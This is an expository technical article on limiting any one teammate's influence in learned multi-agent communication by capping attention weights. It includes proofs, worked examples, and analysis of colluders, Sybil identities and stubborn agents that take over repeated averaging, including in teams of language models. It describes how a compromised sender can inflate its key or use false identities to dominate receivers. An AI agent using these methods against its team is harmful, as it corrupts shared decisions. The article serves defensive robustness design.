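# Capping attention weights to limit one teammate's influence in multi-agent communication

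## How a receiver weights its teammates' messages

A weight ceiling limits the share that any one teammate's message can take in the combined message on which an agent acts. The idea applies to cooperative multi-agent systems, in which teams of learned agents, such as simulated vehicles, robots or units in a strategy game, exchange messages while they work. Many of these agents combine incoming messages by attention, a learned weighted average in which a single message can take nearly all the weight. This works well when the sender is the only teammate that has seen something important, but badly when the sender is broken or hostile. A ceiling protects the team against a bad sender but also weakens useful messages that should get a high weight.

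### Partial views and learned messages

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (the mapping from what it has observed to what it does) to increase total reward. In the cooperative version, several agents act at once and share one reward. The usual formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Each agent receives a local observation, which never shows the full state of the world, and chooses an action based on its own history of observations. The agents' joint action then determines the reward and the next state.

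Messages can give an agent some of the information it cannot observe itself. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) demonstrates this with a simple lever game. Each round draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and each agent knows only its own identity number. The team earns more when its agents pull more distinct levers. After training, agents that could not communicate covered 59% of the levers, while agents that could communicate covered 94% when they learned from reward alone. In a second task, where cars must cross a junction without colliding, communication helped more as the cars' field of vision shrank.

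Developers usually train such teams centrally and run them decentrally. During training, a critic (a network that estimates how well the team is doing) may use every agent's internal state. At run time, each agent has only its own observations and its teammates' messages. In the systems discussed here, those messages are vectors of real numbers whose meaning emerges in training, so an engineer cannot check whether a message is true just by reading it.

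### Equal weights

Call the agent that emits a message the sender, and the agent that combines incoming messages and acts on the result the receiver. The simplest way to combine messages is to average them, and CommNet, the architecture of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, does exactly that. Each agent broadcasts its hidden state, the vector in which its network summarizes what it has seen so far. Write $v_i$ for the vector that sender $i$ contributes, its value. A receiver with $n$ senders computes the aggregate

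$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i .$$

Each of the $n$ senders has weight $1/n$, whatever it sends. This rule works when the team grows or shrinks, and it doesn't depend on the order of the agents. It also doesn't account for relevance, so a car about to enter the junction counts as much as one driving away from it.

The trained agents partly made up for this equal weighting. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that many messages in the traffic task had a length close to zero, which suggests that agents kept quiet unless they had something to report. A CommNet sender can't change its weight, but it fully controls the length of its vector, and a long enough vector dominates even an equal average. Any limit on weights therefore also needs a limit $R$ on the length of each value. Without $R$, one sender could move the average arbitrarily far. Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown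 point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move an estimate arbitrarily far.

### Learned weights

*TarMAC* (Targeted Multi-Agent Communication; Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) replaced the equal weights with weights that depend on the messages and on the receiver's situation. Most later work followed this architecture.

At each time step a sender computes two vectors from its hidden state and broadcasts both. One is the key, which Das and colleagues call a signature and which encodes the kind of recipient the message suits. The other is the value, which carries the content. In their experiments the key normally had 16 entries and the value 32. At the next time step the receiver computes a query from its own hidden state, a vector as long as the key that represents what the receiver currently needs. The score of sender $i$ is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the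 square root of the key's dimension $d$:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, and the weights multiply the values:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i .$$

The receiver's recurrent network updates its hidden state using $z$ and the new local observation, and the policy uses that state to choose an action. Task reward trains the whole chain, without direct supervision of which teammates each agent attends to.

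Because the receiver exponentiates the scores, only the differences between them affect the weights. A sender that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight, and a sender that scores three points higher gets about 20 times as much.

In one episode from the *TarMAC* experiments, four agents search a grid for colored shapes, and agent 4 needs a blue one. When agent 2 passes over blue, agent 4's attention moves to agent 2, and agent 4 later arrives at the spot. Das and colleagues infer that agent 2's key probably encoded the color and its value the coordinates. They also stress that the sender's key helps determine how much of its message each receiver takes in. This lets a loyal sender direct its message to the teammates who need it, but it also lets a sender try to increase its own weight.

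Recent systems keep this design. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equations, except that the sender broadcasts a single vector and the receiver derives both key and value from it with its own weight matrices. The sender loses little control, since it still determines the key by choosing the message. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) describes MARC, which applies softmax to query-key products, and tests it on StarCraft battles, among other tasks. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) describes CA-MAMBA, which trains teams inside a learned simulator. Its agents communicate only through attention over teammates' previous actions and internal states.

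Attention beats averaging on some tasks but not others. In the *TarMAC* grid task, when all four agents looked for the same color on the larger map, both methods succeeded 89.5% of the time. When the agents had different targets, attention reached 85.8% and averaging 82.4%, a gap not much larger than the error bars. The gap was clearer on a hard traffic task with up to 20 cars, where attention reached 84.6% and CommNet 78.9%. A second round of messages before each action raised attention's figure to 97.1%. This pattern makes sense, because unequal weights help when some messages matter more to a given receiver than others do. But when Pina and colleagues later ran CommNet and TarMAC on a pursuit game with heavy penalties for trying to catch prey alone, CommNet learned the task and TarMAC failed.

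### One set of scores, two situations

Take a receiver with five senders and scores of 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0. (TarMAC also lets an agent attend to its own message; the example leaves that out.)

| Sender | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Softmax weight | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
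| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Let the values be single numbers between −1 and +1, so that $R = 1$. A positive value means the target is to the east and a negative value means it is to the west. The receiver walks east if the aggregate is positive and west if it is negative. Sender 1 sends +1, and the other four each send −0.5, a weak vote for west. Attention gives an aggregate of about 0.82, so the receiver goes east, whereas equal averaging would give −0.2 and send it west.

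Suppose first that sender 1 is a scout and the only sender that can see the target, which is in the east. The other four are guessing. Sender 1 is the informed sender, meaning the one teammate with the information that determines the right action. The receiver finds the target if it weights the messages by attention, but misses it if it averages them.

Suppose an attacker controls sender 1. The target is in the west, and the four weak votes are based on real but poor evidence. The attacker sends the same key and +1 that the scout would have sent. With attention, the receiver picks the wrong direction, although averaging the messages would have given the right one.

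The receiver's inputs are identical in the two situations, so any fixed rule that computes weights from this one set of messages must return the same weights in both, and the receiver will walk the wrong way in one of them. A better scoring network does not help, because its inputs would also be the same in both situations. The designer can only choose how much performance to lose in each situation, or add information from outside the exchange, such as the sender's track record.

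Scouts are common enough that researchers build tasks around them. In *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) used a game called Secret, in which five agents choose among 20 actions at every step. Only one action earns a reward, and only one agent knows which. Even there, TarMAC, which uses softmax attention, was the weakest architecture they tried, and a variant that weighted each message independently of the others did best. They suspected that softmax interfered with the gates that switch messages on and off. One of the StarCraft scenarios in the MARC experiments has the same structure, with one overseer and two roaches against four reapers. All units start at random points, and only the overseer knows where the enemy is.

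### The compromised teammate

In the second situation, one of the $n$ senders is compromised, which means that an attacker or a fault chooses its messages. Any guarantee holds only under the following assumptions. At every step, the compromised sender can choose any key and any value, but the receiver shortens values longer than $R$. The compromised sender cannot change the other senders' messages, the receiver's query or the receiver's network. It may know the defence and optimize against it. The receiver knows that a teammate may be compromised, but not which one.

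Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, use a similar model. Their malicious agent follows its normal action policy and corrupts only its messages, so its actions do not reveal that it is malicious. Malicious agents do not collude. The paper also traces how a corrupted message changes the aggregate, which in turn changes the receiver's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each action. The receiver makes a mistake if this changes which action has the highest estimate, and otherwise acts as it would have anyway.

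In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) altered selected messages on their way to one receiver at a time. In their larger traffic task, one version of the attack, active in about half of the time steps, raised collisions from 0.14 to 18 per episode among agents that shared their raw observations. The same attack had no measurable effect on collisions among agents that chose each message from a vocabulary of four. Neither team used attention, and the attacker altered messages in transit with full knowledge of the victim's network, so the numbers do not carry over to a compromised sender under softmax attention. They do show that corrupting the messages a single agent receives can severely damage the whole team's performance, and that the effect depends heavily on the form of the channel.

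Attention is different because each sender controls its own key, which affects the weight its message receives. Suppose the compromised teammate is sender 5, whose score of 0 earns it a weight of 0.02, and sender 1 is an honest scout. If sender 5 raises its score to 4, it and the scout each receive a weight of 0.47. If it raises its score to 7, its weight rises to 0.95 and the scout's falls to 0.05. Lengthening a key that points in the query's direction always raises its score, so softmax sets no limit below 1 on the sender's weight. The attacker has to guess the query's direction, but this may not be hard. Das and colleagues trained all their agents with one shared set of parameters, as many developers do, so a compromised teammate has a copy of the layer that forms the receiver's query, though it lacks the receiver's hidden state.

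The ceiling $c$ is the largest attention weight that any one sender may receive, so $\alpha_i \le c$ for every $i$. The same ceiling must apply to all senders as long as the receiver cannot tell them apart. Since the $n$ weights must sum to 1, $c$ cannot be smaller than $1/n$. At $c = 1/n$ the weights are equal, as in CommNet, and at $c = 1$ attention is unrestricted. With the scores above, a ceiling changes the weights only if it is below 0.88.

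Influence is how far the aggregate, or the receiver's action, can move when one sender swaps its message for any other permitted message and everyone else's message stays the same. If sender 1 keeps its key and flips its value from +1 to −1, the aggregate falls from 0.82 to −0.94, a move of 1.76. Under equal averaging, the same flip moves it by 0.4. Influence differs from a sender's current weight, and a sender with little weight can still have a large influence. Sender 5 has a weight of only 0.02, but if it raises its score to 7 and sends −1, the aggregate falls from 0.82 to −0.90, and the receiver again turns west.

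## What a weight ceiling guarantees about the receiver's decision

A sender can raise its own weight, so a useful guarantee has to cover every message it might send, whatever its current weight. A ceiling gives such a guarantee if two further conditions hold.

### How far one sender can move the aggregate

Assume that

1. no value is longer than $R$,
2. no weight exceeds $c$, and
3. raising one sender's score never raises another sender's weight.

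If one sender replaces its key and value while the other messages and the receiver's query stay the same, the aggregate moves by at most $2cR$.

To see why, let sender 1 change its message in a way that raises its score, so that its weight goes from $a$ to $a'$. (If the score falls instead, read the swap backwards.) By condition 3 no other sender gains weight. Each other sender $j$ gives up some amount $d_j \ge 0$, and because the weights always sum to 1, these amounts add up to $a' - a$. The aggregate changes by

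$$z' - z = a' v_1' - \Big(a v_1 + \sum_{j \ne 1} d_j v_j\Big).$$

The coefficients inside the bracket add up to $a + (a' - a) = a'$, so the bracket equals $a'$ times a weighted average of the old values. Call that average $u$. Then

$$\|z' - z\| = a' \, \|v_1' - u\| \le c \cdot 2R,$$

because neither $v_1'$ nor $u$ is longer than $R$, and two such vectors are at most $2R$ apart.

The worst-case bound does not depend on the old weight $a$, so it is the same for a sender the receiver currently ignores as for one already at the ceiling. The bound is also tight. If all five senders send +1, the aggregate is 1. With $c = 0.4$, a compromised sender can claim a weight of 0.4 and send −1, which lowers the aggregate to 0.2, a change of exactly $2cR = 0.8$.

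Without condition 2, $c$ is 1 and the bound becomes $2R$, which guarantees nothing because any two weighted averages of these values already lie within $2R$ of each other.

Condition 1 is as necessary here as it was for CommNet's equal weights. If sender 5 keeps its key, and therefore its weight of 0.016, but changes its value from −0.5 to −100, the aggregate falls from 0.82 to −0.78 and the receiver walks west. Since softmax gives every sender some weight, a large enough value can change the receiver's decision under any ceiling, and the breakdown point stays at $1/n$, as for a plain average.

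The receiver has to shorten the vector that the weight multiplies. In the design of Huang and colleagues, this is the value produced by the receiver's own matrix, not the incoming message. When a receiver runs several attention computations ("heads") in parallel and joins the results, the bound applies to each head, and with $H$ heads the joined aggregate can move by up to $2cR\sqrt{H}$.

Discrete messages already have a maximum length. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to send either one-hot messages (a single 1 among zeros) or strings of $b$ bits. A one-hot message has length 1, and a bit string has length at most $\sqrt{b}$. The proof above depends only on the largest distance $D$ between two permitted values, so the bound tightens to $cD$. For one-hot messages $D$ is $\sqrt{2}$,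 and for bit strings it is $\sqrt{b}$. This assumes that the receiver rejects anything outside the vocabulary.

Discrete messages of 32 bits performed as well as continuous messages in a predator-prey game but worse in a lever game. When three robots carried a package together, one-hot messages did about as well as continuous ones, while longer bit strings did worse. Li and colleagues chose discrete messages to make communication easier for people to interpret, and they did not test against a hostile sender.

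Condition 3 is easier to overlook. A receiver might compute its weights with a network that reads all the messages together, under a ceiling of 0.4. At first, senders 1 and 2 send +1 and have weight 0.4 each, senders 3 and 4 send −1 and have weight 0, and sender 5, which is compromised, sends +1 and has weight 0.2. Sender 5 then sends −1 in a message that causes the network to move the 0.8 from senders 1 and 2 to senders 3 and 4. The aggregate changes from +1 to −1, the full $2R$, although sender 5's weight never exceeded 0.2 and no sender's weight exceeded 0.4.

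Softmax satisfies condition 3, because raising one sender's score enlarges the denominator for the others and so lowers their weights. A ceiling can break the condition, depending on where the surplus weight goes. Sharing the surplus in proportion to the other senders' softmax weights preserves the condition, provided the step is repeated whenever it pushes another sender over the ceiling. Sharing it equally does not, since in the running example with $c = 0.4$, this raises sender 4's weight from 0.136 to 0.148 when sender 5 raises its score from 0 to 9.

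### When the preferred action cannot change

A shift in the aggregate changes the receiver's action only if it changes which action has the highest estimated value (Q-value). Let $L$ be the most that any single action value can change per unit of movement in the aggregate. One compromised sender can then change each action value by at most $2LcR$. At worst it lowers the preferred action by that amount and raises a rival by the same amount, which closes the gap between them by $4LcR$. The margin is the gap between the best action and the second best. If

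$$\text{margin} > 4LcR,$$

no message from any one sender can change the receiver's choice.

With $R = 1$ and $L = 0.5$, a ceiling of 0.4 requires a margin above 0.8, and a ceiling of 0.2 requires a margin above 0.4. Suppose the receiver values walking east at $0.5z$ and walking west at $-0.5z$, so that $L = 0.5$ and the margin is $|z|$. Sender 1 again has by far the highest score. This time all five senders point east, with sender 1 sending +1 and the others sending +0.5. Then sender 1 switches to −1.

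| Ceiling | Margin required | Aggregate before | Aggregate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.94 | −0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Only the ceiling of 0.2 certifies the original choice, and it is also the only one at which the receiver keeps walking east. With five senders, 0.2 is the lowest possible ceiling because it makes all the weights equal, so no ceiling can bring the required margin below 0.4 for this team. To certify decisions with smaller margins, the designer has to reduce $L$ or $R$, or add senders.

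The receiver can run this check while it works, even if one of the messages it has received is already false. The guarantee covers every permitted replacement, including the message the compromised sender would have sent if it were honest. So if the margin computed from the received messages exceeds $4LcR$, the receiver would have chosen the same action had that sender been honest. An attacker can still narrow the margin until the check fails, which leaves the receiver with an uncertified action and perhaps a reason to fall back on its own observation. But if the margin under honest messages is above $8LcR$, the attacker cannot make the check fail, because it can reduce the margin by at most $4LcR$.

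Many policies sample their action from a softmax over action preferences. If $L$ limits the change in each preference, one sender can multiply the odds between any two actions by at most $e^{4LcR}$. In the example, this bound is 2.2 for $c = 0.4$ and 1.5 for $c = 0.2$.

In practice, $L$ is hard to bound tightly. For a network built from standard layers, multiplying the most that each layer can stretch its input gives a valid upper bound, but it is usually far above the true value, so many safe decisions will go uncertified. Measuring the slope at sampled inputs gives a smaller number but no guarantee, since an attacker may find an input where the slope is steeper. Bounding the difference between two action values directly helps, because whatever they have in common cancels. $L$ also depends on training, and a policy can learn to amplify a capped message, which undoes the effect of the ceiling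 even though the attention weight stays within it.

The certificate also covers only one step, because the calculation holds the receiver's hidden state fixed. In TarMAC, each aggregate updates that state, so an attacker that never changes a decision within a single step could still shift the state a little at each step. Ruling that out would require a bound on the recurrent network over the whole episode.

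### Inputs that bypass the ceiling

The architecture of Li and colleagues gives teammates' messages a second path to the policy, besides the aggregate considered so far. Its policy receives the aggregate joined to three other vectors: an encoding of the agent's own observation, the agent's own message before it becomes discrete, and the full list of attention weights. The additional connections help training because the step that makes messages discrete blocks the gradient (the signal used to adjust each layer).

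That system has no ceiling. Suppose a developer caps the weights that form the aggregate but still gives the policy the original softmax weights as a second input. A compromised sender that raises its softmax weight from nearly 0 to nearly 1 then moves the second input by up to $\sqrt{2}$ in Euclidean distance, whatever the value of the ceiling $c$. If the policy receives raw scores instead, the sender can move that input without limit, because a key with a larger norm can always raise the score.

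Passing on the capped weights is safer, though it still adds to the sender's influence. One sender can move the list of capped weights by at most $\sqrt{2}\,c$, the worst case being a sender that goes from 0 to $c$ entirely at the expense of one other. If $L_w$ is the policy's sensitivity to that list, the required margin rises from $4LcR$ to

$$2c\,(2LR + \sqrt{2}\,L_w).$$

Auditors of such a system should trace every quantity that depends on a teammate's message and reaches the policy, including gates that switch messages on and off. Each quantity needs its own term in the bound or must be removed.

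### Colluders and false identities

If $k$ compromised senders act together, they can hold up to $kc$ of the weight. We can replace their messages one at a time to show that the aggregate moves by at most $2kcR$ (and never by more than $2R$), so the required margin becomes $4LkcR$. In the five-sender team, two colluders can take 80% of the weight under a ceiling of 0.4, compared with 40% under equal weights.

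The ceiling $c$ cannot go below $1/n$, so the colluders can always claim $k/n$ of the weight. Keeping most of the weight with honest senders requires $c$ below $1/(2k)$. That is possible only if $n$ is greater than $2k$, so honest senders must outnumber colluders. With ten senders and two colluders, any ceiling from 0.1 up to just under 0.25 works.

Here $n$ is the number of senders a receiver can hear at that moment. If three of five teammates drive out of radio range, a ceiling of 0.4 limits the other two to a total weight of 0.8. The receiver must then raise the ceiling to at least 0.5 or put the remaining 0.2 elsewhere, such as on its own observation. Assuming that $k$ is small is also risky when all agents run copies of one network, as TarMAC's do, because a fault in the shared parameters can affect the whole team at once.

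A ceiling per identity also assumes that each identity belongs to a different agent. In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins under several names and keeps each one's weight within $c$. Three names are enough to take all the weight at $c = 0.4$, and ten are enough at $c = 0.1$. Setting the ceiling to $1/n$ and updating $n$ as senders arrive doesn't prevent this. With $h$ honest senders and $m$ false names, the attacker gets $m/(m+h)$ of the weight, which approaches 1 as $m$ grows.

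The ceiling can't detect false names, so the defence has to make them hard to exploit. A fixed team can issue one cryptographic key per vehicle before deployment and ignore messages without a valid signature. An open team, where agents come and go, can apply one shared ceiling to all names that have the same owner or machine, as long as the attacker cannot forge that link.

### What repeated rounds add up to

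A second round of messages before each action gave TarMAC its best traffic result. The second round also gives a compromised sender another way to influence the receiver, because honest agents pass on information they received from that sender in the first round.

The standard model of this process is the DeGroot model, in which each agent holds an opinion and, in every round, replaces it with a weighted average of the opinions it hears. Suppose one sender never updates, and everyone else gives it weight $c$. After one round its opinion makes up a share $c$ of theirs. In the second round they take $c$ from it directly and $1 - c$ from one another, and a share $c$ of that second part is also its opinion. The total is $c + (1-c)c = 1 - (1-c)^2$. After $r$ rounds it is

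$$1 - (1-c)^r .$$

| Ceiling | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 64% | 92% | 99% | over 99% |

For $k$ colluders with the same opinion, $kc$ replaces $c$. To keep a single sender's share at or below $S$ after $r$ rounds, a designer needs $c \le 1 - (1-S)^{1/r}$. For two rounds and a 40% limit, the largest allowed $c$ is about 0.225, slightly above the 0.2 that each of five senders would get under equal weighting.

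*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of takeover in teams of language models. Building on a known result about opinion dynamics, it shows that a single agent that never updates eventually converts every agent connected to it, as long as the others keep none of their starting beliefs. The attacker needs neither a good reputation nor a high weight. Slower updating by the others makes little difference. If each of them keeps half of its current opinion in every round, a sender with weight 0.1 gains 5% of the remaining share of their opinions per round instead of 10%, and holds a 40% share after ten rounds.

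What does stop the takeover is a permanent anchor. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which Abedini and colleagues adopt, each agent mixes its starting belief back in at every round. Let $\psi$ be the weight that an agent's final opinion gives to its peers, with $1 - \psi$ left for its own starting belief. In a large team where everyone hears everyone and gives the attacker weight $c$, the attacker's final share is

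$$\frac{\psi c}{1 - \psi(1-c)} .$$

With $c = 0.1$, this is 47% for $\psi = 0.9$ and 9% for $\psi = 0.5$. It reaches 100% only when the anchor disappears. For small teams, the paper gives the weight at which the attacker accounts for more than half of the average final opinion, including the attacker's own in the average. With six agents and $\psi = 0.7$, that weight is 0.29, so a ceiling of 0.25 would prevent this but 0.4 would not. A team that exchanges learned messages could create a similar anchor by feeding each agent its own observation at every round, not only before the first.

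A ceiling has no effect in the star network that Abedini and colleagues analyze, where the outer agents hear only the central agent. Each outer agent has a single sender, so its lowest possible ceiling is $1/1 = 1$. If the central agent is compromised, its share approaches $\psi$ as the team grows, whatever weight the agents would otherwise give it.

Researchers disagree about how well averaging describes real exchanges. Abedini and colleagues report that the Friedkin-Johnsen model closely matched their experiments with several families of language models, whose opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) argues that both models fit poorly because an average can never leave the range of the starting opinions, while real deliberation sometimes does. Neither paper tests agents that exchange learned vectors. Such agents pass every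 aggregate through further layers before sending it on, and those layers can dampen or amplify a false message. For these agents, $1 - (1-c)^r$ is a good reason to keep the number of rounds low, but it isn't a guarantee.

### When a large group reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when repeated averaging leads a large group to the right answer. In their model each agent starts with an independent estimate that is correct on average but noisy. The agents then average according to a fixed table of weights, where $T_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. If the group settles on a common opinion, that opinion is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and the long-run shares $s_j$ satisfy

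$$s_j = \sum_i s_i T_{ij} .$$

An agent's long-run share depends on how much weight others give it and on how large their own shares are. Golub and Jackson call a group wise if its final opinion approaches the truth as the group grows. They prove that a group is wise if and only if the largest long-run share shrinks to zero. As long as one agent keeps a fixed share, its error never averages out.

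A ceiling on each weight does not achieve this, as one of their examples shows. Every follower gives a leader weight $c$ and keeps the rest for its own opinion, while the leader gives the followers a total weight of $\delta$. The leader's long-run share is then

$$\frac{c}{c + \delta},$$

however many followers there are. With $c = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$ the leader ends up with half, and with $\delta = 0.01$ it ends up with 91%. At $\delta = 0$ it takes everything, which is the sender that never updates. Golub and Jackson point out that the followers' weight on the leader can even shrink towards zero without making the group wise, if $\delta$ shrinks just as fast.

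Their conditions for a wise group therefore compare the weight coming in with the weight going out. No small group may receive unboundedly more weight from the rest than it gives back, a property they call balance, and small groups must also spread their attention widely enough. An engineer can design honest agents to meet both conditions. But a compromised agent can choose to give the others no weight, and if the honest agents keep averaging without an anchor, no positive ceiling prevents it from eventually controlling the group's estimate.

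The theorem also assumes that no agent starts with near-perfect information. *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022) shows that, for groups of fixed size, the error is smallest when each agent's share is proportional to its accuracy (the inverse of its variance). Equal shares are best only if all agents are equally accurate, and in a team with a scout, accuracy differs widely.

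A similar condition applies to agents that act in turn, each seeing what some earlier agents did. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2017) find that agents who treat every action they see as independent evidence are sure to learn the truth only if each agent's influence on the group is negligible. An agent's influence depends on how many chains of observation lead back to it, so early movers have more influence. In their experiment, people in sequences of 40 guessed which of two states was true. Seeing others' guesses improved the accuracy of the last eight people by 12.6% when each person saw about a quarter of the earlier guesses, but by only 5.7% when each saw about three quarters, because more links gave early mistakes more ways to affect later guesses.

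### Limiting a sender's total weight across receivers

Even the lowest possible ceiling can leave one agent with a large share of the group's opinion. *Degree-Weighted DeGroot Learning* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one agent, the hub, is linked to everyone, while the others have about two links each on average, including the one to the hub. All agents weight their neighbors equally, which is the strictest ceiling each can apply. The hub still keeps a third of the final opinion however large the group becomes, because it receives about half of every other agent's attention. If agents instead weight each neighbor in inverse proportion to its number of links, the hub's share shrinks to zero as the group grows.

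A ceiling on individual attention weights can still let one sender have more than the average total weight across the team. In a table of attention weights with one row per receiver and one column per sender, each row sums to 1, and each column sum is one sender's total weight. The ceiling limits the individual entries. In a team of six where everyone hears the other five, a ceiling of 0.4 lets one sender receive a total weight of 2.0, twice the average.

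Softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1 but doesn't limit the column sums. *RADAR* (2026), which describes a learned route planner, reports that under softmax a few locations receive large weights from many rows, while most columns stay uniformly low. It instead uses doubly stochastic attention, in which every row and every column sums to 1. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard, 2026) explains the usual method, the Sinkhorn algorithm, which starts from the exponentiated scores and alternately rescales the rows and the columns until both sum to 1.

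Under the column limit, an attacker gains nothing by raising its score by the same amount at every receiver, because the column step cancels the increase. A sender can gain weight at one receiver only by losing weight at others. But the limit does not protect the individual receiver. Suppose each of six agents listens to exactly one teammate, and no two listen to the same one. All rows and columns sum to 1, yet every receiver depends entirely on a single sender, and the bound on its aggregate is again $2R$. A designer who worries about both targeted and broadcast attacks has to impose both limits, which are compatible because equal weights always satisfy them.

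Doubly stochastic weights seem to meet Golub and Jackson's condition, but only if every agent averages according to its row. Lapenna and colleagues recall a classical result that products of such tables converge to equal shares of $1/n$ if the agents mix well enough, and Tian and colleagues call these networks democratic. A compromised agent can ignore its row and repeat the same message forever. If ten honest receivers equally split the total weight of 1 allotted to that agent, each gives it 0.1, and after ten rounds its message makes up 65% of their opinion.

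The column limit is also harder to run in a decentralized team. Enforcing it requires every receiver's scores, but at run time each agent knows only its own. The agents would have to exchange scores before weighting any messages, and a compromised agent could falsify the scores it reports. Lapenna and colleagues add that the repeated rescaling can be slow, and that developers usually find the number of repetitions by trial and error. A per-receiver ceiling needs none of this, because each receiver can apply it to the messages it already has.

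## Computing attention weights under a ceiling

Softmax can return any weight up to 1, so a receiver with a ceiling has to correct its weights or compute them differently. If it lowers every weight above the ceiling to the ceiling and then rescales all the weights to sum to 1, the rescaling can push a weight back above the ceiling. Take four senders with softmax weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.4. Cutting the first weight to 0.4 leaves a total of 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.5, 0.375, 0.0625 and 0.0625, so the first sender is above the ceiling again.

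Repeating the two steps brings the weights closer to the ceiling, but they never reach it. After ten rounds, the two largest weights are still 0.407. A receiver that stops after a fixed number of rounds therefore has a slightly higher effective ceiling than the one its designer used in the guarantee.

### Fixing the capped weights and sharing the rest

The correct procedure never rescales a weight that has reached the ceiling:

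1. Compute the softmax weights.
2. Set every weight above $c$ to $c$ and leave it there.
3. Share the rest of the total among the other senders, in proportion to their softmax weights.
4. If one of them now exceeds $c$, return to step 2.

In the example, the first sender stays at 0.4, and the other three share 0.6 in the ratio 0.3 : 0.05 : 0.05. That gives them 0.45, 0.075 and 0.075. The second sender now exceeds the ceiling, so it is capped at 0.4 too, and the last two split the remaining 0.2. The final weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

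The procedure never has to release a sender it has fixed. Each time it fixes one, the excess weight goes to the others, which raises the factor that scales them up. A fixed sender scaled by the new factor would exceed the ceiling by even more. The loop is also short, because at most $1/c$ senders can be at the ceiling at once, which is two when $c = 0.4$.

Martins and Kreutzer (2017), in *Learning What’s Easy*, define these weights as the solution of an optimization problem, which they call constrained softmax. It picks the distribution closest to softmax among all those that respect the bounds. "Closest" refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With $p_i$ for the softmax weights and the same ceiling for every sender, the problem is

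$$\min_{\alpha} \sum_i \alpha_i \log \frac{\alpha_i}{p_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le c, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1 .$$

At the solution, moving a little weight between two uncapped senders must not reduce the divergence. This holds only if the ratio $\alpha_i / p_i$ is the same for both, so uncapped senders keep the proportions that softmax gave them. The weights therefore have the form

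$$\alpha_i = \min\left\{ c, \; \frac{e^{s_i}}{Z} \right\},$$

where the single number $Z$ makes them sum to 1.

The formula also shows that constrained softmax meets condition 3 of the influence bound. If one sender's score rises, $Z$ cannot fall, so no other sender gains weight and the $2cR$ bound applies.

Martins and Kreutzer compute the weights by sorting the senders and going down the list once, which takes time proportional to $n \log n$. For training, let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to weight $\alpha_i$. The derivative with respect to the score of an uncapped sender is

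$$\alpha_i \, (g_i - m),$$

where $m$ is the average of the $g$ values over the uncapped senders, weighted by their $\alpha$. For a capped sender the derivative is zero, so training gets no signal about that score. The loss does have a derivative with respect to the ceiling, which means that training could adjust $c$ along with everything else. In a team whose members are all honest during training, task reward would then raise the ceiling whenever more weight on the top sender helps. A designer who relies on the guarantee should keep $c$ out of the trainable parameters.

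### Large scores and clipped scores

A compromised sender can also exploit rounding errors. The algorithm of Martins and Kreutzer keeps a running sum of the exponentiated scores and subtracts each capped sender's term from it. In 32-bit arithmetic, if one sender in a small team scores 20 points above the rest, its term is so large that the others are lost to rounding. Subtracting that term leaves zero, and dividing by zero makes the remaining weights meaningless. A receiver avoids this by computing a fresh softmax over the uncapped senders after each round of capping, starting from the highest score among them. It should also reject keys that contain infinite or undefined entries.

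*Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure of this form and proves that it returns the exact solution. It reports that two earlier algorithms, the one by Martins and Kreutzer and another for minimum weights, lacked such guarantees, and that one of the two can return wrong answers. Developers can easily check the output of any implementation. The weights must sum to 1, and none may exceed $c$. The ratio $\alpha_i/p_i$ must be the same for all uncapped senders, and no capped sender may have a higher ratio.

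The same paper shows that a common ceiling on the weights is equivalent to cutting the highest scores down to some level and then applying ordinary softmax. For the team with scores of 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0 and a ceiling of 0.4, that level is about 1.6. The correct level depends on all the other scores, so always cutting at 1.6 can't replace the algorithm. If senders 2 and 3 also score 0, a cut at 1.6 leaves sender 1 with a weight of 0.55, which is above the ceiling.

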